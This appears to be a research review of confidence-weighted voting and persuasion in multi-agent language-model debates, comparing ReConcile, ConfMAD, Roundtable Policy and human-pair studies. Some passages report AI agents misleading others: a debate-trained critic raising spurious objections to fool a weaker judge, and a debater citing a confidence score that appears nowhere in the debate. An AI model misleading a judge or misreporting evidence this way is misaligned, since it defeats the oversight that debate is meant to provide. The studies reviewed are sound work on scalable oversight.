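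In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common myths. One agent received the right answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a wrong answer and defended it forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. A judge read both texts in random order, chose one and rated its own confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters each played all three roles, with length limits from 30 to 300 words.

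In their example, two agents debate what happens to someone hit by a penny dropped from the Empire State Building. The calm agent writes that it is harmless because air resistance limits the impact, and the other writes that it would be deadly. The judge chooses "deadly" with a confidence of 4 out of 5, or 0.8. Its token-probability confidence, which compares the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, is 0.92. Agarwal and Khanna multiply the two confidences to get 0.736.

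Their persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the falsehood wins. They plot the results without printing any override percentages, though they describe highly confident errors as "not uncommon". They also define a confidence-weighted version of this rate, which divides the judge's total confidence on the questions it got wrong by its total confidence on all questions.

Suppose the falsehood wins on 30 questions out of 100. If the judge's average confidence is 0.8 on the questions it gets right and 0.6 on those it gets wrong, the weighted rate is 18 / (56 + 18), or about 24%. If the two averages are equal, the weighted rate is 30%, whether they are 0.9 or 0.3. A high weighted rate therefore doesn't show that the judge was sure of its mistakes, although Agarwal and Khanna interpret it that way.

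In the separate confidence charts, the judges usually had higher token-probability confidence when they were right. Stated confidence also tended to be lower on wrong choices, but Phi-4, one of the two largest models, stayed fairly confident in its mistakes. With longer texts, the smallest Llama model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became less confident in their wrong choices but still made them.

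The experiment can't separate the effect of persuasive style from that of the answer itself, because the emotional agent was always wrong and the calm one always right. Agarwal and Khanna also did not have the judge choose between the two answers without any arguments. On questions built around myths, the judge might often have chosen the myth anyway.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) adds persuasive phrases to the same maths solution and compares the scores. Four judge models and six benchmarks gave 24 comparisons for each kind of phrase. Appeals to authority raised the score in 18 of them and appeals to the majority in 11. Random variation alone would raise about half the scores, so only the authority result suggests an effect. A confident tone doesn't always help. Hussain and Nielbo's scripted peers led models to abandon fewer right answers when the peers sounded certain.

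### When persuasive debaters help the judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers, one right and one wrong, over three rounds. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the two answers, which was right half the time, and the judge could question the model.

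| Judge | Accuracy without help | With one consultant | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which like the judge could not see the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall, so judges became more accurate. With a lone consultant, the same method made judges less accurate, because it helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer.

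The result depended on several conditions. Both debaters were equally skilled, could rebut each other and had the same word limit. A tool marked each quotation that matched the story, and Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only those. They also ran the model judges twice, swapping the debaters' order, because the judges favoured certain positions. In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, only the false side could be persuasive, nobody could reply, and there was no source to check. The two results are compatible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which condition matters most.

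An ordinary multi-agent debate meets some of these conditions, since agents can reply to each other. But they usually have no quotation tool and may differ greatly in skill. They also choose their own answers, so a mistaken agent usually argues for what it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. This favours the truth when those beliefs are right, but it also makes a sincerely mistaken agent more persuasive than one told to defend a falsehood.

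Later research has narrowed Khan and colleagues' conclusion. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate without further training helps only if the critic can classify answers better than the judge. It also describes an experiment in which training a model to debate maths problems before a weaker judge made the model's answers more accurate, but its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In the paper's own experiments, though, debate kept the judge's performance steady during training and prevented the drop in accuracy that otherwise followed the peak.

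*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues, who tested four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the gap grew. The type of judge also matters, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). These findings are a problem for debates among language models, where a weaker agent has to judge a stronger agent's argument without human help.

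### One strong agent against two weak ones

In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated over 2,500 debates about basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and equal pay. Agents supporting and opposing a proposal argued for three turns and were told never to waver. After each turn, a neutral agent, always GPT-4o, picked the most persuasive debater. The debate questions have no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence but can't show whether the neutral agent was misled.

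Choi and colleagues treated each company's larger model as the more capable one, for example Claude 3 Sonnet over Claude 3 Haiku. They ran every match-up again with the sides reversed, because GPT-4o already leaned towards some positions. Before any debate, it chose equal-pay legislation 80% of the time and the opposing view 1% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4o sided with the first group listed.

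| Debate | First group supports the proposal | First group opposes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large models against one large | 63.5% | 60.6% | 62.1% |
| Two small models against one small | 72.1% | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| One large model against one small | 74.3% | 60.2% | 67.3% |
| Two large models against one small | 83.2% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| One large model against two small | 66.3% | 57.8% | 62.1% |

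Choi and colleagues conclude that the neutral agent conforms to the majority, but their figures for debaters of equal ability don't show that a majority has any influence beyond its extra speaker. The agent was choosing one of three debaters, so a random choice would favour the group of two about 67% of the time, and these majorities did slightly worse than that. The result for strong models is more striking by the same comparison, because GPT-4o picked a large model facing two small ones 62% of the time, while a random choice would pick it only a third of the time.

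Much of this advantage may come from one pair of models. In one-against-one debates, GPT-4o sided with Qwen2.5-7B over Qwen2.5-3B in 249 of 299 turns (83%). In the other three pairs, the stronger model won only 57 to 63% of turns. Choi and colleagues suggest that the smallest model argued too poorly to be persuasive.

Choi and colleagues also repeated some debates with the proposals reworded to favour the opposite side. The large model's average share against a small one fell from 67% to 57%, while the share for groups of two rose to between 70% and 72%. They describe the patterns as consistent, but in this version adding a second debater had more effect than using a stronger model. They did not report a reworded version of the debate between one large model and two small ones.

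It also matters which model plays the neutral agent. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) reports a conformity rate of only 3.13% for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in simulated discussions. A reasoning model in GPT-4o's place might have been harder to persuade.

### Both sides expect to win

Weighting agents by confidence deliberately gives a strong agent more influence, provided its confidence reflects its strength. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested how models' confidence changes during a debate. They ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models, and after each round both debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

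Two debaters' ratings of their own chances of winning should always average 50%, however unequal the debaters or lopsided the topic. If one side has a 70% chance, the other has 30%. Checking the ratings therefore doesn't require knowing who deserved to win.

| Opponent | Average rating after the first round | After the last round |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
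| An identical copy, with the debater told that its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their own chance of winning at 75% or more. The debaters were already overconfident after their opening speeches and became more so as they read their opponents' replies. A debater may reasonably become more confident after a good round, but its opponent should then become less confident, so there is no good reason for their average confidence to rise.

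The last row is the most informative because the debaters began with the correct figure and then moved away from it. When debaters were prompted to consider how they might lose, their confidence rose less, but it still rose.

These ratings concern the chance of winning a debate, which depends on the judge as well as the arguments. The debaters also had to defend an assigned side, so some may still have been acting as advocates when they rated themselves. An agent that is free to change its answer might respond better to a strong objection. The experiment can't show whether the right agent is usually more confident, since neither side of a policy debate is simply right.

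Confidence may rise because each round adds more of the agent's own writing to the conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the confidence that six open models assigned to their own answers with their confidence in identical answers from a user. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced this overconfidence. The study did not test debates, so the connection to Prasad and Nguyen's results is a guess. Changing who appears to have written the earlier speeches would be an easy way to test it.

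### Confidence before and after the argument

These results are a reason to weight votes by the confidence agents state in the blind round. Arguing raised the debaters' confidence without raising their average chance of winning. In a vote that multiplies odds, like the one in the four-against-one example, a rating of 72.9% counts as odds of 2.7 to 1 and a rating of 83% as 4.9 to 1. An agent's vote would gain weight just because it had kept arguing. If every agent's confidence rose equally, the ranking would not change, but a stubborn agent could gain weight relative to one that took an objection seriously.

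Weighting votes by confidence after a debate may also count the same evidence twice. In the concert example, suppose agent 5 becomes more confident in 38 because agents 2 and 3 also chose it. A weighted vote would then count the answers of agents 2 and 3 once as votes and again through agent 5's higher confidence. Blind confidence can't be inflated in this way.

An agent's role can affect how reliable its confidence is. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), one agent constructed an answer and another audited it. Confidence based on token probabilities detected serious reasoning failures with an AUC of 0.804 for the constructor but only 0.634 for the auditor. The same confidence score may therefore deserve less weight when it comes from an agent criticising another agent's answer.

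The case for blind confidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared it with post-debate confidence as a weight in the same vote. Post-debate confidence has some value, since Wang and colleagues used it to flag most of the unanimous wrong answers in their debates. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's blind confidence scores were nearly useless.

Blind confidence ratings are also hard to use when a sound argument persuades an agent to change its answer, because the rating applies only to the old answer. The group then has to either ask for a new rating, which may be inflated, or count only the blind votes and lose the correction.

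## ReConcile and the confidence-weighted vote

In *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), agents see one another's stated confidence while they debate, and the final vote gives more weight to confident answers.

### From blind answers to a vote

ReConcile uses three different models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The main experiments used OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2, all from 2023. In round 0, each agent reasons step by step, answers, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. A script then groups the answers and gives every agent the number of supporters for each one, along with their reasoning and confidence. The prompt therefore includes the size of any majority, whereas Hao and colleagues' prompts never mentioned one.

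The prompt also contains examples of explanations that have changed an agent's answer. In one example, ChatGPT first answered that the tongue is not part of a creature's head, then corrected itself after reading a human explanation that the tongue is inside the mouth and the mouth is part of the head. Chen and colleagues collected four such examples for each agent and showed them to the other two, so that they could learn what kind of explanation persuades that agent.

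The agents then revise their answers and confidence scores. The debate ends when all three agree, or after three rounds. The vote uses the latest scores, which the agents state after reading their peers' responses, so it can have the double-counting problem described in the previous section.

Because language models state high confidence for most answers, Chen and colleagues convert the scores into weights that are further apart.

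| Stated confidence | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

The score of an answer is the sum of the weights of the agents that gave it, and the answer with the highest score wins. If the vote used the raw confidences and all three agents stated between 0.6 and 1.0, one agent could never outvote the other two when they agreed, because their total would be at least 1.2 and its own at most 1.0. With the converted weights, one very confident agent can outvote two fairly confident ones.

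Suppose that three agents answer the concert question, where the right answer is 40.

| Agent | Answer | Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

The answer 40 wins by 1.0 to 0.8, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. Now suppose that agent 1 makes the mistake and answers 38 with a confidence of 1.0, while agents 2 and 3 answer 40 with 0.85 and 0.75. The answer 38 wins by the same 1.0 to 0.8, even though the majority is correct. The lone agent's answer wins in both cases because the formula uses only the answers and the confidence scores. On questions with two possible answers, the weighted vote is more accurate than a majority vote only if the lone agents that win in this way are right more than half the time.

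Small differences in confidence can also change the outcome. If agent 3 had stated 0.80 instead of 0.75, its weight would have been 0.5 and the vote would have tied.

### What the weights added

For most benchmarks, Chen and colleagues used 100 questions. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. AQuA has algebra problems, and the last column covers questions about dates. The models are old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

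| Method | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, the best of the three models alone | 73.7% | 66.7% | 79.3% | 60.3% | 78.7% |
| Best debate among three copies of one model | 71.3% | 68.3% | 83.0% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Majority vote over nine ChatGPT answers | 74.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| ReConcile | 79.0% | 74.7% | 85.3% | 66.0% | 86.7% |

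ReConcile did clearly better on StrategyQA and on dates, and the gains remained on the full test sets, where it scored 78.4% and 84.5%. On the other three benchmarks, the best other method scored within about 1.5 points of it. On GSM8K, Claude 2 alone also scored 85.3% when its prompt included examples of convincing explanations.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time on StrategyQA. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.2% when three copies of ChatGPT replaced the three models, to 74.5% without the convincing examples, and to 76.7% without the grouping of answers. Removing confidence from both the discussion and the vote had the smallest effect, lowering accuracy to 77.7%. Results varied by about 1.5 points from run to run.

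ReConcile also compares ways of choosing the final answer. Taking the most confident agent's answer gave 74.7% accuracy, a majority vote 77.1% and the weighted vote 79.0%. A further test compared five sets of weights, a majority vote and the raw confidence scores. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 79% on StrategyQA and from 82% to 85% on GSM8K, and the adopted weights came first or joint first on both. With 100 questions, each percentage point is one question. Since the researchers chose the weights based on results from these same questions, the advantage could be due to chance.

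Weights can affect the result only when the agents still disagree at the end. Chen and colleagues report that the agents agreed on every question by round 3. But in that round the three agents were 77.0%, 76.7% and 77.0% accurate and the team was 78.7% accurate. These figures would be equal if the agents had all given the same answers, so it is unclear how many questions the weights decided.

The examples of convincing explanations also raised the agents' confidence, sometimes without improving their arguments. Asked whether ten gallons of seawater could crush a six-year-old, Bard without the examples compared the water's weight, about 82 pounds, with the child's 44 pounds and answered yes with a confidence of 0.7. With the examples in its prompt, it compared volumes instead, argued that the child would drown, and answered yes with a confidence of 0.95. Yes was the expected answer, but the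 second argument isn't about crushing, and its vote would have had a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the first.

### The best weights for voters of known reliability

Chen and colleagues chose their weights by trial. For a simple case, however, probability theory gives the best possible weights. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, attribute the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). Suppose that there are two options, equally likely beforehand, and that each voter is right with a known probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote is then right as often as possible if each voter has the weight

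*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The rule is equivalent to multiplying the odds, as in the four-against-one example. Taking logarithms turns the product of the odds on each side into a sum of weights, and the option with the larger sum is more probable.

Two agents that are each right 80% of the time have a weight of 1.39 each (using natural logarithms), or 2.77 together. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60, so it should outvote them. Its odds of being right are 99 to 1 and their combined odds are 16 to 1, so it is right about 86% of the time when they both disagree with it.

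Now suppose that the third agent claims 99% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Its weight should be 0.85, so it should lose when the other two both disagree with it. They are right about 87% of the time in those cases, but a vote weighted by the claimed 99% still picks the third agent's answer.

Trusting the third agent's claim of 99% accuracy, instead of taking a majority vote, raises this group's accuracy by 3.3 points if the claim is true, but can lower it much more if the claim is false. With a weight of 4.60, the third agent decides every question, because the other two can never outvote it. If it really is right 99% of the time, so is the group, compared with 95.7% for a majority vote. If it is right only 70% of the time, the group's accuracy is also 70%, which is 16.4 points below the 86.4% that a majority vote would reach.

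The formula has no upper limit, so an agent that states 100% confidence gets infinite weight and can't be outvoted. ReConcile caps weights at 1.0, and an agent with that weight only ties with two agents that each state 80% confidence. The cap protects the group from an overconfident agent but also limits the influence of a reliable one.

The log-odds rule gives no weight to an agent with *p* = 0.5 and a negative weight to one below 0.5, because on a yes-or-no question, a vote from an agent that is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer. ReConcile's weights, by contrast, are always positive. The rule changes when there are more than two options, because a vote from an agent that is usually wrong can still be evidence for its answer. For example, an agent that is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options picks each of them only 20% of the time.

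The rule is optimal only with the voters' true reliabilities, as *Towards Group Learning* (2022) points out, and in practice someone has to estimate them. An agent that has answered all 20 test questions correctly has an estimated reliability of 100%, so its weight is infinite. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule is best for every possible set of reliabilities when these are known only from past answers. For short records, they analyse the more cautious weight *p* − ½, which is 0.49 for an agent at 99% and 0.30 for one at 80%. The two agents at 80% would then outvote the one at 99% by 0.60 to 0.49. This weight is safer when the estimates are poor, but it can't make full use of one outstanding voter.

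### Voters who share a mistake

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the rule's only truly restrictive assumption. Two agents that are right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes should count as one vote, with a joint weight of 1.39 instead of 2.77. An objector that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, so it should outvote these two agents but lose to two equally accurate independent ones.

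Partial overlap has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli found among nine judges, they count as about 1.4 votes under his formula. Their joint weight would then be roughly 2.0, and the objector should still win.

The rule also fails on misleading questions like the concert problem. If an agent is right 80% of the time overall but only 20% of the time on such questions, its weight on them should be negative, but a group that knows only the agent's overall record will give it a weight of 1.39. Having agents state their confidence in each answer could in principle correct this, if they were less confident on such questions.

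### When sharing confidence helps two people

Psychologists have studied the same problem with pairs of people. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed two people two brief images, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the image they thought contained the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

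Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity by how quickly their choices became accurate as the contrast increased. They then compared the pairs' performance with several models of what the two people might be communicating. The model that fitted the data assumes that partners share only their confidence in each decision. Under this model, if their sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the pair's sensitivity can be at most (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

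Two equally sensitive people can therefore do 41% better together than alone. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair does 6% better than its stronger member, and if one is a quarter as sensitive, it does 12% worse. The break-even ratio is about 0.4. In this model, a given level of confidence counts equally from either person, so a much weaker member gets too much influence even when both report their confidence accurately.

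The experiments supported this. Fifteen pairs whose members had similar sensitivity did better than the stronger member alone. When Bahrami and colleagues secretly added noise to one person's images, the benefit disappeared, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than the stronger member.

Two more experiments separated the effect of talking from the effect of learning the right answers. Pairs who could share only their choices did no better than their stronger member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Talking still benefited pairs who never learned the right answer. *Does interaction matter?* later compared discussion with simply following the more confident person. Both methods were equally accurate when the two people were similarly reliable, but discussion was more accurate when their reliability differed, because people considered how credible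 their partner's confidence was.

ReConcile uses the same table to convert every model's stated confidence into a vote weight, so a model that habitually states 1.0 has twice the weight of one that habitually states 0.85, even if both are equally accurate. The team still did well on AQuA despite its members' unequal accuracy, scoring 66.0% when Bard alone scored 33.7% and Claude 2 alone scored 60.3%. ReConcile's agents exchange explanations as well as confidence, so the limit for people may not apply to them.

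### Following the more confident person

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found that combining two people's answers can help even if they never talk. Koriat had 38 people do a version of Bahrami and colleagues' task alone and state their confidence. He put everyone's confidence on a common scale so that habitually confident people would not dominate, then paired the participants on paper and took the more confident member's answer to each item. The combined answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

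Koriat then analysed judgements about which of two lines was longer and which of two shapes was larger. These tests were designed to include many items that most people got wrong. The table shows the percentage of right answers, and "better" and "weaker" refer to overall performance.

| Items | Better member | Weaker member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
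| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

On questions that most people got wrong, following the more confident member of a pair was worse than relying on either member alone, and following the less confident one was better. The same happened with general knowledge questions. When two people disagree, the more confident one is more likely to be right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

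Koriat explains this by assuming that people draw a few clues at random from a common stock and become more confident the more their clues agree. Suppose that 70% of the clues people associate with the question point to Sydney, and that each person draws five and follows the majority. About 84% of people will choose Sydney, and on average 77% of their clues will support that choice. Those who choose Canberra will mostly have drawn three clues for it and two against, and on average only 64% of their clues will support it. The people with the right answer are less confident because their answer is unpopular.

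Language models trained on similar text may also rely on the same clues. If their confidence depends on these clues, a correct minority on a misleading question will tend to be less confident than the majority, and weighting by confidence will further reduce its influence. Later debate experiments have directly tested whether the correct agent is more confident.

Following the more confident answer can still work on average. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* explains that this depends on whether a field has more cases that most experts get right than cases that most get wrong. But success on average does little to protect correct minorities, because a correct minority exists only on questions that most of the group got wrong.

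### Weights from a graded record

A group can also judge agents by their past results instead of what they claim about themselves. In *Roundtable Policy*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer practice questions while other language models graded each answer from −100 to 100 and added a margin of uncertainty. The average grades go into a table showing how well each model does in each subject. For a new question, the nine models answer separately, and an aggregator model is given their answers and past scores in a prompt and writes a combined answer. No formula fixes how much each score counts.

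In eight of nine science subjects, the combined answers scored 1.4 to 6.2 points higher than the best single model. In biology, the nine models scored between 42 and 52, and the combined answers scored 47.6, lower than eight of the models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that combining answers can't correct errors that the agents share.

A table from a single round of grading was worse than no table, and the combined answers fell below the average of the individual models. Results improved with every increase in graded rounds that Yao and colleagues tested.

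They also compared the method with other ways of combining models. The table shows gains over the average single model, and its second column covers writing research proposals.

| Method | Gain on science questions | Gain on proposals | Tokens per science task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.0% | 2.4% | 4,830 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 3.7% | 2.8% | 4,830 |
| Debate as in Du and colleagues | 11.0% | 5.1% | 14,510 |
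| ReConcile | 11.4% | 8.9% | 14,620 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 13.4% | 9.3% | 15,310 |
| Roundtable Policy | 13.0% | 11.0% | 5,360 |

The confidence-weighted vote did no better than a majority vote on science questions, and ReConcile barely beat ordinary debate. ReConcile's larger advantage on proposals is harder to interpret, because the graders agreed much less about writing than about science.

The comparison doesn't show that graded records are better weights than stated confidence. Roundtable Policy's aggregator writes a new answer that can combine the strengths of several, while a vote can only choose among existing ones. Mixture-of-Agents, in which models also combine one another's answers, did about as well on science without a graded record. Yao and colleagues consider Mixture-of-Agents, the debate methods and Roundtable Policy comparable on science. Roundtable Policy clearly uses less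 computation, at about a third of the tokens. The evaluation may also be circular, because language models graded both the practice answers and the final ones, but when Yao and colleagues repeated the grading with four other small models, their method still came first or second each time.

A graded record prevents an agent from gaining influence by stating 99% every time. But it gives an agent the same weight on every question in a subject, so it can't show when a usually weak agent has the right answer. The pairs studied by Bahrami and colleagues had a similar limitation when they learned the result of each trial but could not share their confidence, and they only matched their stronger member. A vote could use both kinds of information by calibrating each agent's stated confidence against its own record. The agent in the earlier example would then get a weight of 0.85 whenever it stated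 99%. This would require many graded answers from each agent at each level of confidence, on questions similar to the ones the group is about to answer.

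## ConfMAD and whether the right agent is the more confident

ReConcile applies one table to every model's confidence. ConfMAD, the system Lin and Hooi (2025) introduced in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, instead corrects each model's scores against that model's own record, then lets the more confident agent decide. Any confidence-weighted scheme depends on the right agent being the more confident one, and Lin and Hooi also counted how often this happened.

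### Two debaters with a score each

GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Both agents first answered without seeing each other's answers, then took turns for two rounds. GPT-4o-mini always spoke first, so its partner had read its newest argument before replying. Each message included a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the prompt told the agents to pay special attention to the scores and to examine low-scoring answers further. The answer with the higher score in the last round became the group's answer. In the comparison debates, the agents saw no scores, and a coin toss settled any remaining disagreement.

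Lin and Hooi first ran debates without confidence scores between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. When only one agent's blind answer was right, the pair agreed on that answer in 45.1% of cases on one benchmark and 40.5% on the other, and on a wrong answer in 16.2% and 23.2%. The rest, more than a third on each benchmark, ended in disagreement, where a useful confidence score would help most.

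ConfMAD uses either an agent's stated confidence or a score based on token probabilities. The token-probability score covers only the final answer and equals *P*^(1/*n*), where *P* is the joint probability of the answer's *n* tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 therefore scores √0.36 = 0.6.

### Three ways to calibrate

Lin and Hooi fitted the corrections on each model's blind answers to between 200 and 1,000 practice questions from the same benchmark. Zhu and colleagues instead trained models to state calibrated scores.

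- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the raw score *s*: P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*As* + *B*))), where *A* and *B* are the fitted numbers.
- Histogram binning sorts the answers into bins by raw score and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin: P(right) = right answers in the bin / all answers in the bin.
- Temperature scaling works on *z*, the numbers that the model computes for each possible token before turning them into probabilities: *q*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*). A *T* above 1 makes the model less certain. This method applies only to token probabilities.

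Platt scaling can change which of two models has the higher confidence score. Suppose GPT-4o-mini is right 70% of the time when its score is 95, and Phi-4 is right 80% of the time when its score is 85. Phi-4 would then have the higher score after calibration, despite its lower raw score.

In the debates with Phi-4 on MMLU, Platt scaling of token probabilities cut the expected calibration error of the final answers from 18.2 points to 1.0. For stated confidence, the error fell only from 14.3 to 10.2, perhaps because the scaling curve came from answers the agents gave before reading each other's arguments.

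### The win rate

Lin and Hooi define the win rate as the share of disagreements, excluding ties, in which the correct agent had the higher score. The table covers GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on 2,000 MMLU questions.

| Score | Win rate, blind round | Win rate after one debate round | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, raw | 60.8% (129 of 212) | 27.3% (27 of 99) | 80.1% |
| Token probability, Platt | 66.8% (263 of 394) | 57.5% (100 of 174) | 83.5% |
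| Token probability, temperature | 68.3% (231 of 338) | 58.5% (86 of 147) | 83.3% |
| Stated, raw | 66.9% (206 of 308) | 62.4% (93 of 149) | 82.9% |
| Stated, Platt | 66.3% (216 of 326) | 55.7% (83 of 149) | 83.4% |
| No scores | n/a | n/a | 80.5% |

With calibrated token probabilities, the right agent was the more confident in two thirds of the blind disagreements. Always trusting Phi-4, the better model, would have settled about 55% of them correctly, because Phi-4 alone was only 1.9 points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini on MMLU. The confidence scores therefore contained some information about individual questions.

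The 60.8% figure overstates how well the raw token probabilities did, because it covers only 212 disagreements and leaves out ties. If the raw run had about as many disagreements as the calibrated one, about 180 were ties. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers the win rate to about 56%.

After one round of debate, the win rate with Platt scaling fell to 57.5%. The scores may be just as reliable as before, because the disagreements that survive a round are a selected set. Suppose that no score changes and no new disagreement arises. The right agent starts out more confident in 263 disagreements and less confident in 131. If debate settles 163 of the first group and 57 of the second, the right agent is more confident in 100 of the 174 that remain, or 57.5%. This could happen if disagreements end sooner when the better argument and the higher score are on the same side.

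Selection is a less plausible explanation for the fall in the raw token probabilities' win rate to 27.3%. To produce that fall on its own, debate would have had to settle about four fifths of the disagreements in which the right agent was more confident and only one in eight of the others, so the scores themselves probably changed too. After one round, the group would have done better to follow the less confident agent.

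Lin and Hooi do not report win rates for the last round, although its scores determine the group's answer.

### What the scores changed

Debates with calibrated token probabilities reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 80.5% without confidence scores. The gain could come from the agents reading the scores during the debate or from choosing the more confident answer at the end.

The individual agents' accuracies help to separate the effect of their revisions from that of choosing the more confident answer. Without confidence scores, GPT-4o-mini ended at 80.6% and Phi-4 at 80.4%, and picking between their answers at random gives the group's 80.5%. With scores, they ended at 83.3% and 82.7%, an average of 83.0%. The agents' revisions therefore account for about 2.5 points of the gain, and choosing the more confident answer added only half a point. That choice could make little difference because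 the agents already agreed on 94% of the questions, compared with 91% without scores.

The scores therefore worked mainly by leading agents to change their answers. Debate corrected a wrong blind answer on 223 questions with calibrated token probabilities and on 165 without scores. Lin and Hooi do not count the right answers that agents abandoned during debate.

One debate printed in the ConfMAD paper shows how agents can misuse confidence scores. The question was which crops people grew at the Yang-shao sites in ancient China. GPT-4o-mini, under the name Bob, chose an option that included maize, with a score of 71. Llama, under the name James, chose millet, cabbage and rice, with a score of 85, and pointed out that maize came from the Americas. Bob accepted this sound argument and switched. In the last round, however, Bob also cited James's "high confidence score of 92", which appears nowhere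 else in the debate. James cited its own score of 85 as a further reason to trust its argument.

### Where calibration or debate did not help

The next table gives accuracy in percent for all the benchmarks. BIGGSM has maths problems with long calculations, and MATH has problems from high-school competitions. A few figures differ by up to about two percentage points from those in another of the paper's tables.

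| Partner of GPT-4o-mini | Benchmark | Better model alone | Debate without scores | Token probability, raw | Token probability, Platt | Stated, raw | Stated, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BIGGSM | 62.8 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama | MMLU | 82.0 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama | MATH | 60.0 | 69.3 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
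| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Phi-4 | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| Phi-4 | MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Phi-4 | MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

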